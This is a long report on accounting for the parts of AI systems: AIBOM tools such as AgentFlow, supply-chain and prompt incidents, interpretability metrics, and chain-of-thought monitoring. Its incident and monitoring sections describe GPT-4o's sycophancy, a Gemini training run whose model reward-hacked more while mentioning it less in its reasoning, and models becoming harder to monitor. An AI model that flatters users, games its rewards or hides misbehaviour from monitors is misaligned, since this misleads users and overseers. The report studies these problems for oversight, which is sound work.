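An organization that has a system's source code can search it for parts instead of depending on what suppliers disclose or employees remember. Conventional static analysis, which examines code without running it, follows calls from one function to another. It misses much of an agent's structure because a developer typically gives an agent a tool by adding the tool's name to a list. The framework, a library of ready-made code for building agents, calls the tool later if the model's output includes a request for it.

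*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents an analyzer with rules for these conventions. The paper illustrates it with a program that has two agents. A research agent searches the web and can hand work to an operations agent, which can send email once a person approves. Both agents use the same stored memory.

AgentFlow first looks for 143 constructs that developers use in five popular frameworks to define agents, tools and similar components. It traces each name back to its definition, so the entry "send_email" in a tool list leads to the outside service that sends the email. It then connects each agent to its own prompt, model, tools and memory, and finally adds the connections between agents, including handovers, messages and shared memory.

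The result is a graph whose nodes are parts. Three kinds of link show which parts belong together, which parts can trigger others, and where information can travel. Nobody can predict from the code which tool the model will choose, so AgentFlow includes every path the code permits. An analyst can then query the graph to check, for example, whether text from outside could reach a tool that spends money.

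Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow and three existing AIBOM tools on 100 projects. AgentFlow completed 98 of them and listed 2,295 components with 1,008 links between them. One of the existing tools, from Trusera, listed 3,615 entries, but these were mostly models and software packages, with no agents, prompts or links. Such a list would include the refund assistant's language model but not the fact that it can request payments.

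The published accuracy figures cover one use of the graph, finding risky paths from a prompt to a powerful tool. AgentFlow reported such paths in 238 of 5,399 projects. Two of the researchers checked 100 reports by hand and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path existed but AgentFlow had overestimated the danger of the tool at its end, for instance by treating a restricted calculator as if it could run any code.

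The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found that AgentFlow had missed a risk in nine of them. So about 9 percent of the agents without a report had a risk, which is different from AgentFlow missing 9 percent of all risks. If these agents greatly outnumber those with reports, AgentFlow could miss a large share of all risks. The researchers also looked for errors in the inventories, but the paper gives no comparable error rate for them.

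Several of the misses involved tools that a program attaches while running, or code that did not follow a framework's conventions. AgentFlow also handles only Python programs. If the shop had built its assistant with one of the five frameworks, AgentFlow would probably find the prompt, the hosted model and the two tools. It might miss the filter, which the shop's own code calls directly. It could not find the language model inside the order-lookup service, because that service's code is on another company's machines.

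### Where a model came from

Source code may name the model a system uses, but it doesn't show what that model was made from. Hashes don't help much with undeclared lineage either, because fine-tuning a model or converting it to a more compact format changes its hash.

Someone who has the weights of two models can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so two models with closely matching weights probably share an ancestor. Without the weights, an investigator can only compare how the models respond to the same questions. This is weaker evidence, because models may also respond alike if their developers trained them on similar text or trained one to imitate the other. The shop could compare only responses, since the vendor does not release its weights.

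A model's name gives some guidance about its lineage, but it is only a claim. Many of the highest-scoring files in Erfan and colleagues' study described repackaged versions of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Nathanson and colleagues list models with disguised lineage among the threats that users should consider.

Another approach is to create the record during training rather than reconstruct it afterward. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a prototype platform that does this. A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings. The platform runs a fixed training procedure, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting AIBOM with a cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the record, and can compare a dataset or model with its recorded hash. Producing the record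 took about 0.4 seconds or less on average, even when training took almost four minutes.

The developer does not write this record, so readers need to trust only the platform that ran the training, not the developer's account. Vandendriessche and colleagues achieve this by restricting what developers can do. Developers can't run their own code, and the prototype supports only certain kinds of task in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The record also shows only that a particular dataset was used, so a deliberately corrupted dataset passes unnoticed if it is correctly formatted.

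If the shop had trained its filter on such a platform, it would have firm evidence of which old messages were used in training, though the filter's scores would be no easier to explain. Each record covers a single training step and includes a hash of the starting model. A reader would need linked records to trace a model back through several generations, but Vandendriessche and colleagues leave automatic linking for future work.

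### Parts that change while the system runs

Some parts of an agent change after its developers complete the inventory. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents support MCP, a standard that lets an operator add a tool without changing the agent's own code. The company that runs the tool can change how the tool works at any time. For browser agents, any web page they visit can also add text to what the model reads.

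The refund assistant has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its inventory has one line for the email archive, and that line stays correct while customers add hundreds of messages a day. The model reads only a few of these messages for each refund. To explain last Tuesday's wrong refund, an investigator needs to know which emails the model read, and the inventory doesn't list them.

For this purpose, the shop needs a log of each refund alongside its list of parts. The log could record which documents the search returned, a hash of each tool's description at the time, the model version reported by the vendor's service, and every tool call with its result. Unlike a static inventory or an AgentFlow graph, which describes what the system could do, the log records what it did. It can also be used to check the inventory, because a logged tool call with no counterpart there means that the inventory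 is missing a part.

Staufer and colleagues found detailed records of actions in 10 of the 30 agents. Another 12 either offered no usage monitoring or only notified customers when they reached a limit. Regardless of what a product records, the shop can log what passes through its own code, but not unannounced changes inside the vendor's service.

### Code that no person has studied

Anyone with access can read every line of ordinary code, so it seems like the easiest part to account for. But that helps only if somebody reads it, and AI tools now produce code faster than people can check it.

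*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set them the goal of doubling their output with AI. The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before the changes take effect. By the end of the period, the company attributed about 90 percent of its pull requests to AI.

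The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company made up most of the difference with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the growth in code with no human reviewer because the total number of pull requests also rose. For every 100 pull requests the company produced in early 2025, it produced about 310 in the same amount of time by April 2026. The number with no human reviewer rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people were not doing less reviewing overall.

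The company also did not single out AI-written code for lighter checks. He and his colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those attributed to AI were no less likely to get a human review and received slightly more comments. The decline affected code in general, so the shop could not tell from a label marking code as AI-written whether anyone had read it.

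The extra code did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, as well as incidents and hard-to-maintain code. The company had also adopted AI tools enthusiastically and set no limit on spending for them, so review may have changed less elsewhere.

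Review counts are only indirect evidence of understanding. A reviewer may study a change carefully and approve it without comment, or comment on formatting without following the logic. He and colleagues cite mixed evidence from other studies. They cite Martin-Lopez and colleagues' *More Code, Less Understanding?* (2026) as evidence that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding and sense of ownership. They also cite *Echoes of AI* (2026), a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, in which code that developers had written with AI help was no harder for others to build on later. Being able to extend a program suggests that a developer understands it, but the developer may still be unable to predict how it handles unusual cases.

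The shop could measure understanding more directly by asking for predictions. The developer who accepted the AI-written date-handling code could write down what it will do with an order delivered on February 29 and with a refund request sent just before midnight in another time zone, then run it to check. If nobody at the shop can reliably predict the results after studying the code, it belongs on the list of unexplained parts, even though every line is available to read.

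## What incident reports show about unexamined parts

Gaps in an inventory matter most when something goes wrong. Several companies have published accounts of faults in their AI products. For each fault, we can ask which part caused it, whether that part was on any list, how long people took to find it, and whether an inventory would have helped.

Companies choose what to publish about their own mistakes, and no one can report a fault they haven't noticed. A few published cases can therefore show how parts fail, but not how often.

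### A compromised package

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. Developers typically install it 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of code. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the computers that installed them.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), executives of the company that maintains LiteLLM, traced the attack to a security scanner in the company's release pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes new versions. Nobody had pinned the scanner to a specific version, and the pipeline ran a version that attackers had compromised. The scanner could read the company's publishing credentials, which the attackers used to upload their own versions of LiteLLM.

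An SBOM for LiteLLM would normally not list that scanner, because it helps to build the package but is not part of what users install. Reading LiteLLM's source code would not have exposed the problem either, since the attackers did not alter the main copy. But once the news broke, users with an inventory of their software versions could quickly check whether they were running either of the bad ones. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also gave hashes for the releases the company had audited, so users could compare their own copies.

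A lock file could have kept the bad versions out. It records the exact version and hash of each package, and the installer rejects anything that does not match. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations had no such protection and fetched the newest version. The estimate compares the more than 119,000 downloads of the bad versions with the roughly 258,000 LiteLLM installations expected while they were available, at the usual rate of about 1,700 a minute.

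PyPI counts 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, while Dholakia and Jaff give about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the number of downloads better, because the usual rate would produce only about 68,000 installations across all versions in 40 minutes.

The first warning reached PyPI 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and 13 users reported the package in all. PyPI now suggests that developers set their installers to ignore any version less than, say, three days old, which gives other people time to find malicious code. But the delay also holds back urgent security fixes unless developers make an exception for them.

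After March, LiteLLM reworked its pipeline to separate the stages and planned to sign releases cryptographically, so that users could verify where a release came from. On October 21, 2026, according to LiteLLM, that pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0. A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. Developers who had locked an earlier version were unaffected, but anyone who upgraded that day and updated the lock file would have recorded the malicious version's hash as the correct one. LiteLLM contained the incident the same day. It later warned that some of its early explanations were inaccurate or incomplete, and published a corrected account on October 23.

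A parts list can also show that a company does *not* have a problem. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including one for using models from the French company Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) told users they were safe from that attack because LiteLLM connects directly to Mistral's service and does not contain the package. CISA expects people to use an SBOM for this kind of check.

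### A changed prompt

On May 14, 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. The cause was a change to its prompt. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that the change was unauthorized, was made at about 3:15 in the morning, and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Users noticed the odd answers, and xAI corrected the problem after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

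An inventory with a hash of the approved prompt could have located this fault almost immediately, if a program had regularly checked the prompt in use against it. The hash would also have to be stored where people who edit the prompt could not change it. xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but the person who made this change bypassed it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. heise online points out that xAI did not explain how that person had such extensive access or why nobody noticed at first.

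xAI promised stricter reviews and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's prompts, so outsiders can now read them, although they still have to trust that the published prompts are the ones Grok receives.

Public records of this kind would have been useful earlier. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February. When Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll in May, xAI did not make clear whether the latest change was responsible. With a log of the prompt in force for each answer, xAI could at least have shown whether Grok gave that answer under the altered prompt.

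The new instruction concerned one topic, but Grok brought that topic into conversations about other things. An engineer comparing the old and new prompts would have seen what had changed, but could not have read this effect directly from the text.

### Faults behind an unchanged model name

An altered package or prompt leaves a changed file to find, but customers who rent a model may have no such evidence of a change. In August and September 2025, bugs at Anthropic degraded the answers of several Claude models. According to the company's dates, quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and its impact grew in the last week. A second affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5.

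On September 12, Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes. The same day, it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second bug, so it was still working out the extent of the fault a week after the bug's end date. It closed the incident on September 17 and published a technical postmortem.

A customer's inventory would have correctly listed "Claude Sonnet 4" throughout. Willison groups these bugs with earlier ones in how Anthropic ran its models and delivered their answers. The G7 list has a place for this kind of supporting software, but a customer cannot see what the vendor runs. Anthropic's own engineers would have found a dated record of changes more useful, because they could have looked for a change that coincided with the first bad answers.

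Such a fault is also hard to notice because it affects only a small share of requests. If a similar bug affected 1 percent of the refund assistant's 500 daily refunds, the shop would see about five strange results a day, mixed in with the assistant's usual mistakes.

### Known parts with unexpected effects

In other incidents, the people responsible knew exactly which parts they had changed but did not foresee the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

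OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April 2025 update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

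A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a new signal can do this. The main signal scores a frank response at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user ratings | Frank response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Neither signal has changed how it scores anything. The training nevertheless favors frankness with the first weights and flattery with the second.

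OpenAI's standard tests before launch showed no cause for concern, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive user trial, and later called this the wrong decision. Its measures in such trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to earn good ratings was likely to do well on them, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing sycophancy.

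The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could do this without a full explanation because it still had the old model. Its "early assessment" of the cause was that each change "may have played a part". Researchers would need controlled experiments that change one part at a time to separate the effects.

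Customers had less information. The product kept the name GPT-4o through this and earlier updates, and OpenAI admits that it did not announce the change in advance and that its release notes had too little detail. A fuller notice would have told customers when the model changed, but it could not have warned them about sycophancy because OpenAI did not expect it.

Ordinary code can surprise its developers in the same way. In July 2026, LiteLLM released a change that moved some instructions within each request to Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud service. The models still gave correct answers, but the change broke prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse work on repeated text and charge less for it. Among the customers who reported the fault, the share of requests that benefited from caching fell from about 90 percent to between 25 and 45 percent, and daily spending doubled or tripled.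 The fault lasted six days and was visible only in the caching statistics and the bill.

A second LiteLLM fault, in September, came from changing one line so that the record of failed requests passed through an existing function that hides passwords. The function had worked on every earlier input, but this record contained a reference to itself, and copying it roughly doubled its size with every retry. The growth became dangerous only when a model provider kept failing while a database was also unreachable. One customer had both problems at once, and its servers repeatedly ran out of memory and crashed.

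A developer had reported growth in that part of the code three days before the stable release, and LiteLLM had merged a fix, but the release did not include it. An SBOM would not have prevented this, since every part was already on record and anyone could read the faulty line. A register of open problems might have, if somebody had been required to check it before the release.

### A penalty that hid the evidence

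Google's case differs from the others because the fault changed the evidence that developers would use to look for it. Models can be trained to write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read this text for signs of reward hacking, which is exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a high score instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the reasoning itself.

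Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

If those signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number of hacks the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that the penalty was working.

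In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model wrote about hacks roughly as often at the end as at the beginning, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the figures may not carry over to larger runs.

A record of the text each penalty applied to might have exposed the mistake. Google had to examine both the solutions and the reasoning, and compare two runs, to learn what the penalty did.

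### Who noticed, and how soon

The last column of this table is a judgment based on the published facts.

| Incident | Part at fault | On a list? | How people found it | Would an inventory have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Scanner in the release pipeline | Probably not on users' lists | User report after 1 hour 19 minutes | Yes, to find affected machines; a lock file could also have blocked the bad versions |
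| Grok, May 2025 | Prompt | xAI had a review process; no public list | Users noticed; fixed within hours | Yes, with regular hash checks |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Something in Anthropic's service | Not on customers' lists | Investigation of quality complaints; one bug lasted a month | Not for customers; possibly for Anthropic |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Several training changes together | Known to OpenAI | User feedback and monitoring, within three days | Only to restore the old version |
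| LiteLLM caching, July 2026 | One code change | Yes | Customers saw higher costs; fixed in six days | Little |
| Google training run, reported October 2026 | Misapplied penalty | Not part of any product | Analysis of the run's outputs | Perhaps to spot the mistake, but not its effect |

An inventory would have helped most where something else had replaced an approved part, because software can detect the replacement without anyone understanding the part. It would have helped least with GPT-4o and the caching fault, where the recorded parts were the ones the developers intended to use.

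People usually noticed the results of a fault before they identified its cause, and subtle results took longer to notice. Grok's off-topic answers attracted attention within hours, while a bug that affected a small percentage of Claude's answers lasted a month. The faults that take longest to notice are the most likely to be missing from published reports, so these times probably make detection look faster than it is.

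This is a reason for the shop to track the refund assistant's daily refund totals, complaints and model costs alongside the list of parts. The shop should also keep the previous versions of the assistant's prompt, code and filter, so it can restore them before it knows what went wrong. Whether it can return to an earlier release of the language model depends on the vendor.

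## Experiments on how much of a model's working can be explained

OpenAI ended the sycophancy incident by restoring the old model, without knowing exactly what had gone wrong in the new one. Predicting such a fault would require knowing more about how the model works, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to learn by studying the calculations inside trained models. If they could say that they understood 80 percent of a model, the shop could enter that figure in its inventory beside the version and the hash. They have published several such percentages, but these measure different things.

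### Rewriting activations as features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Reading these numbers directly reveals little, because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that this may happen because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

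A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations in a form that people may find easier to read. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a version that works in three steps:

1. An encoder calculates a score for each of a very large number of features.
2. The autoencoder keeps the k highest scores and sets all the others to zero.
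3. A decoder rebuilds the activations. Each feature has its own fixed list of numbers, and the decoder multiplies each active feature's list by its score and adds up the results.

In symbols, x is the original list of activations, z holds the scores, x̂ is the rebuilt list, and b is a constant:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Training adjusts the two sets of weights, W_enc and W_dec, to make the squared difference between x and x̂ as small as possible. The remaining difference, x − x̂, is the error, so the original activations always equal the sum of the active features, the constant and the error.

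When the refund assistant's model reads "arrived cracked", the active features might concern damaged goods, deliveries and complaints. People, or another language model, choose these labels afterward by looking at texts that activate each feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a feature may have no meaning that anyone can put into words.

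### Two scores that can disagree

The simplest measure of coverage is the fraction of variance explained. It compares the error with how much the activations vary around their average, x̄:

variance explained = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Loss recovered measures whether the model still works when it receives the rebuilt activations. A model's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Researchers compare the loss with the original activations, with the rebuilt ones, and with zeros in their place:

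loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with rebuilt) / (loss with zeros − loss with original)

The two scores can differ widely. Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is 10 for a long message and −10 for a short one. The second is 1 if the customer wants the money on a different card and −1 if not. The model uses only the second to choose between "refer" and "approve". An autoencoder rebuilds the first perfectly but always gives 0 for the second.

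| Message | Original | Rebuilt | Squared distance from average | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, different card | (10, 1) | (10, 0) | 101 | 1 |
| Long, same card | (10, −1) | (10, 0) | 101 | 1 |
| Short, different card | (−10, 1) | (−10, 0) | 101 | 1 |
| Short, same card | (−10, −1) | (−10, 0) | 101 | 1 |

The variance explained is 1 − 4/404, or 99 percent. Suppose that with the original activations, the model gives the correct word a probability of 90 percent, for a loss of 0.105. The rebuilt activations lack the fact that decides the refund, so the probability falls to chance, 50 percent, and the loss rises to 0.693. Replacing the activations with zeros gives the same loss, so the loss recovered is (0.693 − 0.693) / (0.693 − 0.105), or 0 percent.

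Researchers can avoid this problem by training the autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this damages the predictions less for the same number of active features. When this is the only training goal, however, the features vary from one training run to another, and the rebuilt activations can lead to similar predictions through different computations.

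A high loss-recovered score can also mislead, because replacing a whole layer with zeros raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. If a model's loss is 2.00 normally, 12.00 with zeros and 2.18 with rebuilt activations, the score is 98.2 percent. Whether the remaining 0.18 matters depends on how hard it is to reduce loss by that much.

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They then discarded the autoencoder's error and ran the rest of GPT-4 from the features alone. The loss recovered was 98.2 percent, but GPT-4 now predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Gao and colleagues preferred the comparison of computing power because it is easier to interpret in absolute terms.

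Neither figure measures how much of GPT-4 anyone understood. Performance does not rise in proportion to computing power, so a model trained with a tenth of the computing power is much more than a tenth as good. The experiment also rewrote activations at only one layer, while the other layers ran as usual, unexplained. Even a perfect score would not show that the model was understood. Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder with unlimited features could rebuild every activation exactly by giving each its own feature, but those features would have no useful structure.

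### What the features leave out

The error shrank as Gao and colleagues added features, but it seemed to be leveling off above zero. They suspected that activations contain some structure, or noise, that features of this kind cannot capture.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the error in three open models from Google and Meta. They tried to predict it from the original activations with a linear formula, which only multiplies numbers by fixed weights and adds them up. The formula predicted about half of the error on average, which would not be possible if the error were all random noise. The share ranged from 15 to 72 percent, depending on the autoencoder. The researchers interpret much of the predictable part as features that the autoencoder has not learned but a larger one might capture.

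In the middle layers, the other half stayed roughly constant as autoencoders grew, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. New autoencoders trained on this half did worse and found less interpretable features. It also damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size. A more careful search for the best features reduced it only slightly, but using features from earlier in the model helped more.

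Engels and colleagues also found that they could predict the size of the error. Large autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same passages as small ones. A developer could therefore identify the inputs for which an explanation is poor, which is more useful than a single average error for all text.

Later designs rebuild activations more accurately, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, reports that such gains do not reliably improve results on practical tasks. The survey also describes a problem with treating features as the true parts of a model. When researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. Common, clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary. The rare features may matter most to the shop's security lead,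 who is looking for tricks that nobody has tried yet.

Experiments with artificial data show how much the results depend on the researchers' choices. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test on data built from 128 known features. An autoencoder that could use 20 features at a time recovered 98.4 percent of them, but one that could use 50 recovered only 23.4 percent. Researchers can't make the same check on a real language model, because they have no list of its true features.

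### Readable features in untrained networks

Another way to measure understanding is to count how many features have a good explanation. An autoencoder can have millions of features, so researchers automate the work. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. A model then uses the description to judge whether the words marked in new examples are the ones that activate the feature. If it judges correctly, the description gets a high score.

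In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this score measures anything a model has learned. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and made copies with random weights. These copies could not predict text. They then trained autoencoders on both the originals and the copies, and scored 100 features from each.

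In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, particularly among the larger models. But the scores fell almost to chance when the researchers fed a trained model random numbers in place of each word, so the test measured something, possibly structure in the text. For example, the word "kettle" produces a recognizable pattern even in a random network, and "active on the word kettle" accurately describes a feature that responds to it.

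One difference Heap and colleagues found was that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random networks, the features still responded to only one word or a few. So trained models do appear to contain learned features, but the score does not measure how many.

A year later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept the language model intact and instead fixed part of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, but they were significantly better at detecting known concepts in only 21 and at editing the model's behavior in only 20.

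Researchers have responded by building models whose correct explanation is already known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a language model with layers whose output is designed to be the sum of a few known components. The paper compares a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a layer's output from that same output, with a transcoder, a similar network that predicts the output from the layer's input. The transcoder's features scored 52.6 percent higher than the autoencoder's on a standard measure of similarity to the real components.

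### Tracing one answer at a time

Features describe the state of a model at one point in its calculations. To explain an answer, researchers also have to show how one feature leads to another. Anthropic's circuit tracing does this with a replacement model, in which a transcoder spanning all the layers replaces most of the model's neurons. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and how strongly, in producing a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes the method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features.

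In one case, the researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. To check this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California. The answer changed to "Sacramento".

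By their own rough estimate, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Attention moves information between tokens, and the method copies its patterns from the original model without explaining them. For the refund assistant, the method would not explain how the model connects an instruction in an old email with today's refund.

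The same method can yield much higher figures. On any single prompt, the replacement model can match the original exactly, but only because the researchers add "error nodes" that fill every gap between the two. According to Barez and colleagues, a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model, tested without these corrections, made the same top prediction as the original on only about 50 percent of prompts. A supplier could therefore accurately report 100, 50 or 25 percent for the same method.

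Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models, and researchers now report more precise measures, including two described in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026). The completeness score is the average share of each node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input to the answer without passing through an error node.

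The replacement score can be far lower than completeness because gaps compound along a path. If an answer depends on five steps in a row, and 80 percent of the influence at each step comes through features, completeness is 80 percent. The share that passes through features at all five steps is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

*Cross-Layer TopK* also shows that coverage measures can rank designs differently. Of the four designs it compares, the one that left the most variance unexplained had the second-best replacement score, because it used more features at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues for a stricter test of whether the whole replacement model behaves like the original, including when researchers disturb both in the same way.

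Even a replacement that passed this test might work differently from the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* compares the replacement to a laboratory animal that stands in for another species, and objects that its readable parts may correspond to nothing in the original. The "Sacramento" experiment partly answers this objection because it changed the original model's answer. If the graph had been badly wrong, its predictions about the original would probably have failed.

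Such experiments can still be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers changed a model's answer by editing its activations, but the edit worked through a route that the model did not normally use. The experiment therefore did not show how the model had produced its original answer.

### Whether partial explanations help with safety

The case for partial explanations is that a model's behavior may look fine while its internal working does not. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based only on behavior are not robust against a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. Lindsey and colleagues report that circuit tracing can sometimes reveal worrying steps that are not clear from a model's answers. Understanding the few features involved in one dangerous behavior may be enough, even if the rest of the model remains unexplained.

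Skeptics reply that simpler methods often work better. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test in which researchers tried to make a model answer in a chosen language. Adjusting the activations directly scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for adjusting autoencoder features. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap. In text classification, some studies found that autoencoder features beat the alternatives, but in another study their advantage shrank when researchers added a stronger alternative to the comparison.

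The choice between a probe and an autoencoder depends on whether the developer already knows what to look for. If the shop had access to its language model's activations and wanted to detect hidden instructions in emails, Lamsiyah and colleagues would advise starting with a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples to recognize one thing in the activations. An autoencoder is more useful for exploring a model without a particular target, or for asking many questions about it.

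A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues warn that the original model may contain a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in a replacement model. Features can also be inactive when they should be active. For example, a feature for words starting with "s" may not respond to "short" because a more specific feature for that word has taken over its role. An inactive "deception" feature would therefore not show that a model was honest.

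Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". The evidence so far supports using these methods to investigate a suspected problem, followed by an experiment on the original model, but not to certify that no problem exists.

### Reasoning that a model writes down

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is known as a chain of thought, and reading it takes no special tools. It could be the easiest explanation for the shop to get, if the vendor provides it. But it is only a partial record, as Google's accidental penalty showed.

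*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) described a model's written reasoning as a promising but possibly fragile way to detect an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that could read the reasoning did far better than those that saw only actions and answers, and that longer reasoning was generally more revealing. *Monitoring Monitorability* judged frontier models to be generally, but not perfectly, monitorable. OpenAI also found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which suggested they would have trouble hiding things there.

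The evidence has since become less reassuring. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI similarly observed that when its GPT-6 Astra model misbehaved, the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information than that of earlier models (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, 2026).

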